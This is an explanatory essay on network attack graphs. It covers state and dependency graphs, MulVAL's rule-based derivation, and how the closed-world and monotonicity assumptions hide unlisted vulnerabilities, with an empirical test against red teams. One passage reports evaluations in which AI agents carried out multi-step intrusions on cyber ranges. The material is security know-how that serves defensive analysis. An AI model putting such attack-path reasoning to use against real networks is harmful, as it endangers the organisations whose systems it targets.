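# What Attack Graphs Leave Out: Closed-World and Monotonicity Assumptions, and the Discovery of New Attack Edges

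## What an attack graph is and how it is computed

An attack graph models the attack steps possible in a computer network and how each step makes others possible. Security analysts build one to find out whether an intruder who starts in one place, usually a machine on the internet, could reach another, such as a company's database, by combining weaknesses that each look minor. Vulnerability scanners do not answer that question because they check one machine at a time for known software flaws. Ou (2005), in *A logic-programming approach to network security analysis*, gives the example of a flaw in a public web server that seems harmless while the server holds only public pages. If the server can also write to a shared file store from which office workstations load their programs, an intruder can use the flaw to plant a program there and wait for an employee to run it.

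Red teams (specialists who test a network by attacking it) drew such graphs by hand before they had tools for it. Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002), in *Minimization and Reliability Analyses of Attack Graphs*, describe them filling floor-to-ceiling whiteboards, and judge the method impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. Phillips and Swiler (1998), of Sandia National Laboratories, presented an early design for automating the work in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, and credit the basic idea to their colleague Fred Cohen. Dacier and colleagues had independently developed a similar model, the "privilege graph". Lippmann and Ingols (2005), in *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs*, compared eighteen approaches and found that none had analysed a network of more than 20 hosts (machines on the network).

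### Conditions, edges, facts and rules

A network of three hosts, adapted from *k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, 2013), shows how the models work. Host 0 belongs to the attacker. Host 1 runs a web server and a remote-login service, which lets staff log in from elsewhere, and host 0 can reach both. Host 2 runs the same remote-login service and is the attacker's target. A firewall blocks traffic from host 0 to host 2, so the attacker can reach host 2's service only through host 1. The paper assumes no known vulnerabilities, and the only change here is to add one, in host 1's web server.

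A condition is a fact that an attack step needs or produces, such as "host 0 can reach the web server on host 1" or "the attacker can run programs on host 1". A step's preconditions must hold before it happens, and its postconditions hold afterwards because of it. Jha and colleagues list both for each step, with separate entries for the intruder and for the network. One of their steps exploits a memory error in a remote-login service. The intruder must have at least an ordinary user's privileges on the source machine and lack full administrative control ("root") of the target. The target must also run the service, and the source must be able to reach it. After the step, the intruder has root on the target and the service has stopped running.

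Lippmann and Ingols found that researchers draw attack graphs in different ways. Some use nodes for network states and arcs for attack actions, some use nodes for both, and others use nodes for actions and arcs for states. From here on, "edge" means one attack step, leading from its preconditions to its postconditions, even where a tool draws the step as a node.

A tool computes the edges from a fact base and a rule base. The fact base lists the network's hosts, the connections between them, the services they run, their known vulnerabilities and their user accounts. The rule base states in general terms which conditions allow which attack step, and with what result. A typical rule covers every remotely exploitable flaw in every network service. MulVAL, the open-source tool that Ou built for the thesis, had only about 20 rules. Newly reported vulnerabilities went into the fact base, so the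 rules did not change.

Most of the work is in filling the fact base. In Ou's design, a scanner on each host looks for known vulnerabilities, a second scanner collects settings such as file permissions and running services, a firewall-management tool supplies the permitted connections, and a public vulnerability database supplies the effect of each flaw. The administrator adds a policy listing who may read or change which data, and the tool checks the attacker's derived privileges against it. Older systems required far more manual work. One study that Lippmann and Ingols reviewed reported that an analyst needs from ten minutes to several hours to write down the preconditions and postconditions of a single attack step.

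### Graphs of whole network states

In the older of the two main forms of attack graph, a node represents the state of the whole network at one moment of an attack. Phillips and Swiler's nodes record which machines the attacker has entered, with what level of access, and what the attacker has changed so far. An edge is a single action that turns one state into another. The action may be taken by the attacker or by an unwitting helper, such as an employee who runs a planted program.

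Phillips and Swiler's design takes as input templates of generic attack steps, a configuration file describing the network, and a profile of the attacker's skills and equipment. The generator starts from the goal, looks for templates that end there, fills in the machines and users that meet each template's conditions, and repeats the search from the new nodes. Edges carry a weight, such as the probability of success or the effort required, and standard shortest-path algorithms then find the easiest attacks. Although each template describes a known or hypothesised step, a path can join steps in an order that nobody had written down. They had not yet generated a graph of realistic size when they published.

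Oleg Sheyner and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University formally defined state graphs in a 2002 paper, reprinted in Longstaff and Wing's *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004). They define an attack graph as a tuple G = (S, τ, S₀, Sₛ). S is a set of states, τ ⊆ S × S is the set of possible transitions between them, S₀ is the set of initial states, and Sₛ is the set of states in which the intruder has succeeded. An attack is a sequence of transitions from a state in S₀ to a state in Sₛ.

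Sheyner and colleagues generate the graph by model checking, a technique developed to find faults in circuits and software. The user describes the network as a machine with states and transitions and names a property that should always hold, for example that the intruder never has root on the database host. The model checker searches the reachable states and returns "true" if none of them violates the property. If there is a violation, an ordinary model checker outputs one sequence leading to it. Their modified version collects every state on a route to a violation and all transitions among those states. They prove that the resulting graph is exhaustive, meaning that it contains every violating sequence in the model, and succinct, meaning that it contains no irrelevant states. The guarantee of exhaustiveness covers only combinations of the steps the user entered.

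For the three-host network, this graph has only two states. In the initial state, the attacker controls host 0. The exploit against the web server leads to the second state, in which the attacker controls hosts 0 and 1. No transition leads further, so the model checker finds no violation of the property that the attacker never controls host 2.

Attack graphs can take much longer to compute for larger networks. The first example in the Carnegie Mellon paper has two target hosts and four kinds of attack step. Describing it takes 91 yes-or-no variables, which allow 2⁹¹ combinations, but only 101 of these are reachable, and the tool finished in about 5 seconds. With two more hosts, four more kinds of step and some further vulnerabilities, the graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges and took two hours to build. Model checking took five minutes of that and assembling the graph took the rest, so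 better programming could have reduced the time.

It could not have removed the underlying growth. Suppose an attacker can break into each of ten hosts directly, in any order. A state graph needs a node for every subset of hosts the attacker might hold, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 nodes and 5,120 transitions. Only ten different break-ins are possible, so nearly all of the graph records the different orders in which the attacker could carry them out.

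### Graphs of dependencies

The second form leaves out the order of the attacker's steps. Each node stands for one condition, such as "the attacker can run programs on host 1", and the graph records which conditions and steps each condition depends on. The ten independent break-ins then need only ten edges. An analysis can ignore the order of steps only if no step ever destroys a condition the attacker has or needs, an assumption called attack monotonicity. Paul Ammann and colleagues proposed this approach in 2002, and MulVAL made it widely available.

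Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) call their version a logical attack graph in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*. They observe that a state graph shows how an attack can happen, while a logical attack graph shows why it can happen. Other papers, including *ATAG* (2025), which applies MulVAL to software built around AI agents, call the two forms "state" and "attribute" graphs.

A logical attack graph has three types of node. Primitive facts come straight from the fact base, and derived facts are conditions that follow from the rules. Derivation nodes connect these facts. Each one stands for one application of one rule, so it is an edge in the sense defined above. All the conditions a derivation node depends on must hold together, which makes it an "and" node. A derived fact is an "or" node because any one of the derivations leading to it is enough. Formally, the graph is a tuple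 (Nᵣ, Nₚ, N_d, E, L, G), where Nᵣ contains the derivation nodes, Nₚ the primitive facts and N_d the derived facts. E contains the lines that connect the nodes, L labels each node with its fact or rule, and G is the attacker's goal, which must be in N_d.

Ou and colleagues illustrate this with a web server, a file server and a workstation. An intruder who controls the web server can change files on the file server in two ways. The first exploits a flaw in a file-sharing program. The second uses a setting that lets the web server write to a shared directory, and requires no flaw in the file server's code. The condition "the attacker can change files on the file server" therefore has two derivations, and repairing only the software flaw leaves the second available. Both derivations depend on control of the web server, which appears once in the graph and is linked to each of them.

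For a network of N hosts, the size of a logical attack graph grows at most with N². Ou and colleagues generated graphs for simulated networks of up to 1,000 fully connected hosts on a desktop computer of the time, and the running time grew at a rate between N² and N³. In their trial of Sheyner's tool, 10 hosts with five vulnerabilities each took about 15 minutes and produced 10 million edges. The two programs ran on different machines, and the simulated networks were unusually uniform, with the same vulnerabilities on every host. Neither fact explains the gap, because the running time of Sheyner's tool grows exponentially with the number of hosts.

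### The derivation as a loop

The calculation behind a dependency graph is short. Start with the fact base. Find every rule whose preconditions all hold, and add its postconditions to the list. Go through the rules again with the longer list, and stop when a pass adds nothing new. If F₀ is the fact base, each pass computes

Fₙ₊₁ = Fₙ ∪ {conclusions of all rules whose preconditions lie in Fₙ}

and the loop ends as soon as Fₙ₊₁ = Fₙ. Logicians call the result the least fixed point, the smallest set that contains the facts and to which the rules can add nothing. The loop always ends. A network with finitely many hosts, services and accounts allows only finitely many conditions, and every pass except the last adds at least one.

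MulVAL writes its facts and rules in Datalog, a simple logic language common in database research. Its rule for exploiting a network service keeps track of the protocol, the port number and the account under which the service runs. Without those details, the three-host network comes down to eight facts and two rules:

```
Facts
  control(0)
  link(0, 1, web)    link(0, 1, login)    link(1, 2, login)
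  runs(1, web)       runs(1, login)       runs(2, login)
  flaw(1, web)

Rules
  reach(Y, S)   if  control(X) and link(X, Y, S)
  control(Y)    if  reach(Y, S) and runs(Y, S) and flaw(Y, S)
```

Here control(X) means the attacker can run programs on host X, and link(X, Y, S) means the network lets host X connect to service S on host Y. Under the first rule, an attacker who controls a host can reach whatever that host can reach. Under the second, an attacker who can reach a vulnerable service can take over the host running it.

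| Pass | New conditions | Why they follow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reach(1, web), reach(1, login) | The attacker controls host 0, which has a link to both services |
| 2 | control(1) | The attacker can reach the web server, and it has a known flaw |
| 3 | reach(2, login) | The attacker now controls host 1, which has a link to host 2 |
| 4 | none | No rule has a full set of preconditions that yields anything new |

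By the third pass, the attacker has got around the firewall and can reach the remote-login service on host 2. The service is also running, so two of the three preconditions for taking over host 2 hold. The third, flaw(2, login), is not in the fact base, so the derivation ends with the attacker in control of host 1. The goal of a logical attack graph must be a derived fact, so the tool cannot draw a graph for control(2), and an analyst would record host 2 as safe. That verdict depends on the closed-world assumption that anything the tool cannot derive from its facts and rules is false.

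MulVAL works backward from a goal, such as control of host 2. It looks for rules that would produce the goal, then for ways to satisfy their preconditions, until it reaches facts or runs out of rules. A naive version of this search can run forever because attack rules often form circles. For example, an intruder with root on a machine can change its files, which may let the intruder plant a program and so gain root. MulVAL therefore runs on XSB, a logic engine that stores every answer it computes and reuses it. Ou shows that the engine derives everything that follows from the facts and rules and nothing else, so the direction of search doesn't affect the result. MulVAL logs each successful application of a rule as it runs, and a second program turns the log into the graph.

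MulVAL is still widely used. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (2022) reviews the rules that other researchers have added to it, and *ATAG* lists the ease of adding rules as one of MulVAL's advantages.

### What the graphs are for

Few organisations can repair every flaw as soon as it is reported, because patches can be unstable and some require a restart that interrupts the service. Attack graphs are most often used to decide which repairs matter. In the three-host network, repairing the flaw in the web server stops the derivation after the first pass, so the attacker never gets beyond host 0.

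For larger graphs, Jha and colleagues look for a critical set, meaning attack steps whose removal cuts every route to the goal. Finding the smallest such set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large cases, but they give a fast approximate method with a proven bound on its error. Their example network has four kinds of attack step and an intrusion detection system, which raises an alarm when it detects suspicious traffic. Blocking any one of three of these kinds of step stops the intruder, but blocking the fourth, the exploit against the remote-login service, still leaves a route to the target. Every remaining route sets off the alarm.

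Graphs with probabilities attached can also help to rank defences. In a variant of the same example in Longstaff and Wing's report, an intruder who chooses the best route has a 0.2 chance of reaching the target unnoticed. A second monitor on the traffic between the two target hosts lowers that chance to 0.025, while one installed on the database host lowers it only to 0.16. The researchers chose the underlying detection rates arbitrarily, so these figures illustrate the method and don't measure how well real monitors perform. Jha and colleagues also suggest using attack graphs to reconstruct break-ins and to detect attacks, since a run of alarms that follows a path in the graph is more likely to be a real attack.

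More recently, researchers have used attack routes to describe tests for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The tests take place in a cyber range, a network built for testing human or AI attackers. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two ranges. One simulates an attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, the other an attack on an industrial control system in 7. Agents are scored by the number of steps they complete along the route, so even an agent that never reaches the end gets a score. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the corporate range in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the corporate range in 3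 of 10.

Other test designers vary the graph itself. *Incalmo* (2025) introduces MHBench, a set of 40 test networks whose attack graphs differ in complexity, among other things. Many of the networks are modelled on small businesses with 22 to 50 hosts. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) criticises most existing tests of what an agent does after its first break-in for using small networks and attack paths fixed in advance.

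## The closed-world assumption

An analyst who records host 2 of the three-host network as safe is treating a missing entry as proof that the host's remote-login service has no flaw. The fact base contains no information about whether such a flaw exists.

### Reiter's definition and negation as failure

*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) distinguishes two ways of answering questions from a stored list of facts and rules. Under the open-world assumption, an answer counts only if it follows from the list, and everything else remains unknown. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement that cannot be proved from the list is treated as false. In Reiter's example, if an airline's flight table doesn't list Air Canada flight 103 as connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, a reader concludes that the flight does not connect them.

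The assumption greatly reduces the number of facts that must be recorded. Reiter gives an example with four teachers and three students, and a table that lists four of the twelve possible pairings. An open-world system cannot answer who does not teach student B, because the table only records who teaches whom. It would need eight more entries recording who does not. A closed-world system names the two teachers who have no entry for B. In the three-host network, which has two services, there are six possible entries of the form flaw(Y, S). The fact base contains only flaw(1, web), and the closed-world assumption makes the other five false. This includes the entry for host 2's login service, which is therefore assumed to have no flaw.

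The loop computes a least fixed point D(F), the set of all statements derivable from a fact base F. The closed-world assumption adds "not p" for every statement p outside D(F). Reiter points out that this "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented", and considers it acceptable in most applications. An airline can have total knowledge of its flights because it decides which ones exist, but a network's owner does not decide which flaws its software has, and learns of them only when somebody finds and reports them.

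The closed-world assumption can contradict the database it is applied to. Suppose a database records that host 1 or host 2 has a certain flaw, but not which one. Neither "host 1 has it" nor "host 2 has it" is provable, so the assumption denies both and contradicts the entry. Reiter shows that this never happens in a consistent database of Horn clauses, which are statements with at most one conclusion. MulVAL's rules are Horn clauses, so its denials are consistent, but they can still be false.

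Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, describes the corresponding rule for programs that search for proofs. Such a program may infer "not P" once every possible proof of P has failed. To prove control(2), for instance, it needs flaw(2, login). It finds no such entry and no rule that would yield one, and infers that the attacker cannot control host 2. Clark shows that inferences of this kind follow from a "completed" version of the database. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh explain that the completion treats the rules as giving every possible reason for a fact to be true. For the three-host network, the completed definition of control is

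```
control(Y)  if and only if  Y = 0,
            or some service S has reach(Y, S) and runs(Y, S) and flaw(Y, S)
```

The original rule describes one way to take over a host. Completing the rule adds the assumption that there is no other way, which excludes attacks such as logging in with a stolen password.

### Facts, rules and vocabulary

The assumption closes an attack graph in three places: the fact base, the rule base and the vocabulary that both of them use.

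The fact base holds what a scanner could detect. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) used a scanner that checks each machine against a library of published definitions, each describing how to recognise one vulnerability. At the end of January 2005, the library had 748 accepted definitions for Windows, Red Hat Linux and Solaris. Ou's thesis of the same year puts the number of newly discovered vulnerabilities across all software at thousands a year. If a flaw has no definition, this scanner cannot add it to the fact base.

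Scans also miss connections. Lippmann, Ingols and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating and Strengthening Enterprise Network Security Using Attack Graphs*, note that a firewall may admit traffic from only one address, and a scanner at any other address will not find the opening. NetSPA, the tool they built at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, therefore reads the firewall's configuration files, although at the time it could not read those of routers.

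The rule base fixes which types of attack the tool can model and what each type requires and yields. MulVAL's first version had no rules for flaws that only leak or alter information, because the vulnerability database did not record precisely which information was at stake. Ou and colleagues considered the loss small, because 84% of recorded vulnerabilities either gave an attacker extra privileges or only disabled a service, and MulVAL modelled both effects. Any of the other 16% could appear in the fact base without adding an edge to the graph. A rule can also be too narrow. If host 1 stores a password that works on host 2, an attacker who controls host 1 can log in to host 2 without exploiting any flaw. The rule for control(Y) requires a flaw, so the tool does not derive the attacker's control of host 2.

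Facts and rules can mention only the things named in the model's vocabulary. *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (Reiter, 1981) treats this as a separate assumption called domain closure, under which the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist. The three-host model names three hosts and two services. If an administrator also connects to host 2 from a laptop, the model cannot represent any statement about the laptop, true or false. An analyst who asks about a flaw missing from the model gets the answer "no", which someone can check, but nobody asks about a machine that the model doesn't name.

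Reiter also lists a unique-name assumption, under which different names always stand for different things. If a machine with two network addresses enters the fact base as two hosts, an attacker who takes over one of them does not control the other in the model. When several people write the rules, the same name can also stand for different things. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* found that "User" can mean either an account on a host or a person, depending on who wrote the extension. If one rule produces a condition about accounts and the next requires a condition about people, the two rules may fail to connect.

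### What missing facts can change

As long as no rule contains a negation, omissions distort the graph in one direction only. For any two fact bases F and F′,

if F ⊆ F′, then D(F) ⊆ D(F′).

The proof is by induction on the number of passes through the loop, with the loop run on both fact bases in parallel. At the start, every fact on the shorter list is also on the longer one. If this still holds after n passes, any rule whose preconditions are all on the shorter list also has them all on the longer list, so every fact the next pass adds to the shorter list is on the longer list by the end of that pass. The longer list therefore contains the shorter one after every pass, including the last. The same argument works when rules are added, and when the vocabulary is widened, since new hosts enter the calculation through new facts.

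This property, called logical monotonicity, concerns how the conclusions change when an analyst learns more. It differs from attack monotonicity, which concerns how an attacker's access changes as the attack proceeds.

If the fact base contains only true entries but lacks some, the graph can understate the attacker's reach but not overstate it. False entries can make the graph overstate that reach. Lippmann and colleagues found that the scanner Nessus sometimes reports a flaw only because a program's version number does not rule it out. A graph built from a real scan can therefore be too large in one part and too small in another.

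The result does not hold when rules use negation. MulVAL uses negation when it compares the attacker's derived access with the administrator's policy, because it treats anything the policy does not allow as prohibited. Adding a permission to the policy can therefore remove a reported violation. Forgetting to list a permission causes a false alarm, unlike forgetting to list a flaw, which makes the network look safer than it is.

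As the fact base grows, D(F) grows and the set of denied statements shrinks. "A path exists" is a claim about what D(F) contains, so new facts can never overturn it. "No path exists" is a claim about what D(F) lacks, and one new fact may be enough to overturn it. The three-host network shows how little it takes:

| Entries added | Effect on the derivation | Conclusion that fails |
|---|---|---|
| flaw(2, login) | Pass 4 adds control(2) | The attacker cannot take over host 2 |
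| flaw(2, login) and link(0, 2, login) | Pass 2 already adds control(2) | The attacker must take over host 1 first |
| flaw(1, login), after a repair has removed flaw(1, web) | Pass 2 adds control(1) | Repairing the web server keeps the attacker out |

Adding facts leaves every existing path in place, so the shortest path to a target can only stay the same or get shorter. With flaw(2, login) in the fact base, the attacker needs two break-ins, one on host 1 and one on host 2. If the firewall also has an unlisted opening from host 0 to host 2's login service, one break-in is enough. The distance in the graph is therefore an upper bound on the true distance, but a defender would want a lower bound.

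The last row of the table matters most to an organisation deciding what to repair. Even after the organisation repairs the web server, an unlisted flaw in host 1's login service lets the attacker in again. Hosts 1 and 2 run the same login service, so a flaw in it would probably add both flaw(1, login) and flaw(2, login). The attacker would then take over host 1 in the second pass and host 2 in the fourth.

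A critical set's guarantee therefore covers only the listed routes. The smallest such set contains only the repairs needed to block those routes, so any protection it gives against an unlisted route is accidental.

InformIT's *Proactive Intrusion Prevention and Response via Attack Graphs*, a book chapter on a tool called TVA (Topological Vulnerability Analysis), has an example of such a cut. A firewall admits web traffic to a company's web server and blocks everything else from outside. The graph shows an attacker exploiting the web server and then moving on to the mail server. Only one of the four vulnerabilities inside the network is open to attack from outside, and the chapter concludes that repairing it leaves the attacker no path to the mail server. That holds for the paths in the graph, but the firewall still admits web traffic, so a second, unlisted flaw in the web server could reopen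 the route.

### Worst-case assumptions about listed vulnerabilities

The builders of these tools acknowledge that the output depends on the input. According to InformIT's chapter, TVA discovers all attack paths "given the completeness of scan data", and its results are "only as complete as the input model". TVA's designers make up for missing detail by assuming the worst about each vulnerability the scan reports. If one reportedly gives enough control over a machine, TVA treats it as exploitable even when nobody has published a working exploit.

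Lippmann and colleagues made the same choice for NetSPA, after finding that public vulnerability databases were inconsistent and often lacked details of what an attack requires. NetSPA checks only whether the attacker can reach the vulnerable machine over the necessary service, or already has an account on it if the flaw requires one. In support, they cite an analysis of vulnerabilities announced in the first half of 2004. Roughly 70% were easy to exploit, and exploit code written after the announcement appeared within six days on average. NetSPA can also assume that an attacker who takes over an administrator's machine gains every host that accepts remote administration from it.

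Dropping a precondition from a rule, like adding a fact, can enlarge D(F) but never shrink it. The worst-case assumption therefore compensates for incomplete knowledge of the listed flaws. It does not account for unlisted flaws, which the closed-world assumption treats as nonexistent, the best case for the defender.

Cautious assumptions can still miss attacks that use reported vulnerabilities. Databases first list many memory errors as flaws that can only disable a service, but Lippmann and colleagues note that some later turn out to give an attacker full control of the machine, once someone develops a better exploit. The graph lacks an edge for that attack until the database entry changes.

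### A test against recorded attacks

Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, compared the predictions of the attack-graph tool MulVAL with what human attackers achieved. They knew of no earlier test of such a tool against observed attacks. Their cyber range had more than a thousand virtual machines, and they monitored 199 in eight fictitious organisations. Scripts based on records of 17 real computer users imitated office staff and opened every emailed link and attachment.

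Two teams attacked the networks for 48 hours in November 2012. One was made up of researchers from the Swedish Defence Research Agency, the other of security specialists from the Swedish armed forces. They had to find secret keys hidden on some of the machines, using only public tools and publicly known exploits. They logged 134 break-in attempts and gained full administrative control of 40 machines.

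MulVAL received the network layout and user accounts from the range's configuration files, the permitted connections from the firewall settings, and the vulnerabilities from repeated scans with Nexpose, a commercial scanner. It produced 495,360 attack paths. For each machine, the researchers recorded whether MulVAL predicted that an outside attacker could gain full control of it.

| MulVAL's prediction | Machines | Machines the teams took over | Share |
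|---|---|---|---|
| Full control possible | 80 | 6 | 8% |
| Full control impossible | 119 | 34 | 29% |

The teams did better against the "impossible" machines than against the "possible" ones, but only the results for the "impossible" machines test the closed-world assumption. Each of the 34 break-ins on those machines shows that the label "impossible" was wrong. The 74 "possible" machines that the teams failed to take may still have been vulnerable, since two days of failure do not show that an attack cannot work.

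In all 34 cases, the team had used a vulnerability that Nexpose did not report. One of these, a Windows flaw catalogued in 2008, let the teams into 24 machines. When Sommestad and Sandström added the missing vulnerabilities by hand, only 7 of the 34 predictions changed to "possible". The other 27 remained wrong because MulVAL assigned the attacker an ordinary user's privileges after every remote exploit, although the exploits in question were known to give full control. With that corrected too, MulVAL predicted all 40 break-ins, or all but one according to the paper's conclusion.

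With the added facts, the corrected model also predicts break-ins on the vast majority of machines that the teams never took, if any access to a machine counts as success. A more complete graph wrongly shows fewer machines as safe, but it is less help in choosing what to repair when it marks nearly every machine as vulnerable.

Sommestad and Sandström partly accept the objection that the experiment tested Nexpose more than MulVAL. But they reply that the scanner is part of the method, since researchers recommend attack graphs precisely because a tool can build them automatically from scanner output. They do not expect Nessus to do better, and cite a 2011 evaluation by Holm and colleagues in which scanners detected only about half of the vulnerabilities in a network.

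The networks were also more vulnerable than an average company's, and some machines had not been updated for a decade. Old, well-documented flaws should be easy for a scanner to find, so the state of the networks does not excuse the misses. But because of it, the 29% figure is not an estimate for ordinary networks, particularly as it comes from a single exercise with one tool and one scanner. The attackers did not have to discover anything new, since the vulnerabilities that Nexpose missed had public catalogue numbers dating from 1999 to 2010.

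### How many attack techniques the rules cover

Even with a perfect scan, the rule base would still be closed. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* measures how well MulVAL's rules cover known attacks. It identifies 938 publications from 2005 to 2021 that mention MulVAL. Of these, 38 extend the tool and 21 define new attack rules. Together with the original work, they contain 257 rules for attack procedures, 26 of which the survey attributes to the original.

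The researchers then matched the rules by hand to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that intruders have used, maintained by the nonprofit MITRE. The rules could express 42 of 205 techniques, or about 20%. Coverage was best for stealing credentials (7 of 14 techniques) and gaining initial access (5 of 9). It was poor for keeping access over time (2 of 18) and avoiding detection (3 of 37). No rule expressed any of the 16 techniques for communicating with compromised machines or the 10 for reconnaissance.

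A graph that omits techniques for avoiding detection can still list the right paths, because those techniques may leave the attacker's access unchanged. The gaps in techniques for moving between machines (3 of 9 covered) and raising privileges (4 of 12) matter more, because those are the techniques that edges represent.

The 20% figure understates MulVAL's coverage in one respect, because researchers have tended to write rules for the techniques that intruders use most. ATT&CK records which known groups of attackers have used which techniques, and the 42 techniques that MulVAL can express account for 811 of the 2,390 group-technique pairings, or 34%. The figure overstates coverage in two other respects. A technique counts as covered if the rules can express just one way of carrying it out, and the total includes rules from many separate papers, so an analyst who installs MulVAL with its default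 rules has far fewer.

The survey concludes that MulVAL is not yet a reliable tool for risk assessment. It also calls full coverage unrealistic, because attackers can carry out each technique in many ways and nobody can know them all. ATT&CK itself doesn't include every possible attack, since it is based on observed attacks. When the survey appeared, ATT&CK did not cover attacks on networked 3D printers or machine-learning systems, though researchers had already written MulVAL rules for both.

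## The assumption that an attacker never loses access

Even with a complete list of facts and rules, a dependency graph would not be exact, because it also assumes attack monotonicity, meaning that an attacker never loses what they have gained. Real attacks sometimes crash machines, lock accounts or alert the defenders, and the attacker then loses something that the graph still includes as gained.

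### The 2002 definition

Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik stated the assumption in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (2002). Janse van Rensburg quotes its two parts in *Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs on Computer Networks* (2018). The first is that "the precondition of an exploit, once satisfied, never becomes unsatisfied". The second is that "the negation operator is not used to express the precondition of any exploit", so an exploit can require a condition to be present but not to be absent.

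Both parts can be written as formulas. Let s be the set of conditions that hold at some moment, and let a(s) be the set that holds after attack step a. Then for every step a that is possible in s, and every condition p,

s ⊆ a(s), and a is also possible in s ∪ {p}.

A model without the assumption gives each step three lists: its preconditions, the conditions it adds and the conditions it deletes. The result of a step is then

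a(s) = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

where s \ del(a) is what remains of s once the deleted conditions are gone. Attack monotonicity makes del(a) empty for every step.

A model can have attack monotonicity without logical monotonicity, or logical monotonicity without attack monotonicity. If an exploit crashes its target but no step in the model requires anything to be absent, the attacker loses access along the way. Adding a fact to that model still never makes an attack impossible, because the same steps work in the same order. MulVAL's policy check breaks logical monotonicity, even though the attacker in MulVAL never loses anything.

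### From 2ⁿ states to n conditions

A network described by n yes-or-no conditions has up to 2ⁿ states, which is 1,048,576 for n = 20. A dependency graph of that 20-condition network needs only 20 condition nodes, plus one node for each possible attack step.

Attack monotonicity justifies the smaller graph. If no step removes a condition, a step that is possible now stays possible for the rest of the attack. The attacker loses nothing by taking every step as soon as it becomes available, and the final set of conditions is the same whatever the order of steps. An analysis therefore only has to compute that final set. With n conditions, the loop described earlier does this in at most n + 1 passes. If each pass checks m possible steps, the total is at most m(n + 1) checks, or 1,050 for 20 conditions and 50 steps.

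Once steps can destroy conditions, the outcome depends on the order of the steps, and no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. *SPEAR* (Podder, Caglar and colleagues, 2025) proves that deciding whether an attack path exists is then PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these, and at least as hard as NP-complete ones such as finding the smallest critical set. The proof converts any problem of planning a sequence of actions into an attack on a single host, so even one machine with enough conditions can be a hard case.

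Janse van Rensburg objects that attack monotonicity does not by itself produce the reduction in graph size credited to it. In the thesis's counterexample, an attacker can break into any of n gateway machines directly, and a further target accepts a login only with stolen credentials from n − 1 different gateways. No step removes anything the attacker has gained, but a state graph still needs a node for every subset of gateways, and there are 1,024 subsets when n = 10. The objection is correct for state graphs, but monotonicity allows an analyst to use a dependency graph instead. For the same network, the dependency graph has 11 conditions and 20 attack steps: ten break-ins at the gateways and ten ways of choosing nine sets of credentials to log in to the target.

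Most researchers still assume that an attacker never loses access. Podder and colleagues write that almost all earlier work makes this assumption. *RESTRAIN* (2025), which models attacks on internet-connected devices that trigger one another's actions, says that a defender must enforce monotonicity to keep the number of states manageable.

### How attackers lose access

An exploit can damage its target. Saha (2008), in *Extending Logical Attack Graphs for Efficient Vulnerability Analysis*, observes that a buffer overflow, a common kind of memory error, typically crashes the attacked service, which prevents any other use of it. The remote-login exploit that Jha and colleagues describe also has this effect. The crash hinders the attacker only if a later step needs the service itself, rather than just control of the machine.

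A failed exploit can leave the attacker with fewer options than before. *Simulated Penetration Testing and Mitigation Analysis* (Backes, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017) gives an example exploit that succeeds with probability 0.5, does nothing with probability 0.49 and crashes the target with probability 0.01. After a crash, the attacker can no longer use any other vulnerability on that machine, and a monotonic model cannot represent this loss.

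Failed attempts can also close off access, because many login services disable an account after a set number of wrong passwords. A graph with an edge for guessing a password treats the account as open however many guesses the attacker makes. In the real network, the account may lock before the attacker guesses correctly, and it is then closed even to an attacker who later obtains the correct password another way.

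In the remaining cases, the defender removes something the attacker relied on. Ammann and colleagues' wording also excludes these losses, because under it a satisfied precondition never becomes unsatisfied, whatever the reason.

When an administrator changes a password, the condition "the attacker knows a working password" becomes false. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) models a game between an attacker and a defender on an attack graph that stays the same throughout, and defends that choice on practical grounds. An inspection may fix one flaw in a remote-login program but leave similar ones. It may also change the login credentials but leave the service open because staff need it. After a credential change, however, an attacker who relied on the old password has to obtain the new one, and a dependency graph that already counts the password as known does not show that step.

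Patching a flaw removes an edge from the attack graph, but it may not remove an attacker who has already used the flaw. Saha's method can update a graph quickly when the network's configuration changes, but the updated graph can understate the attacker's access. Suppose the attacker takes over host 1 of the three-host network on Monday and an administrator repairs its web server on Tuesday. A graph computed on Wednesday, with the attacker starting on host 0, shows no way into host 1, although the attacker is still there. To correct the graph, the analyst would have to know about the break-in and enter control(1) as a fact.

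A defender who discovers an intruder may remove many conditions at once by rebuilding the compromised machines, replacing stolen passwords and closing the route the intruder used. *Simulated Penetration Testing* (Hoffmann, 2015) defends monotonicity on the grounds that attackers do not typically lose access rights or passwords once they have them, but makes an explicit exception for attacks that end because someone detects them. This argument is based on intuition rather than measurement, and it is more plausible when nobody notices the intrusion than when defenders are watching.

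### When reordering or repeating steps helps

The usual defence of attack monotonicity is that a competent attacker can work around a loss by taking the steps in a better order or trying again. MulVAL's rule for planted programs relies on reordering. An attacker who has planted a program on a file server needs the server to stay up until an employee runs the program. The attacker may also be able to knock the server offline, but has no reason to do so. The rule therefore does not require the server to be available.

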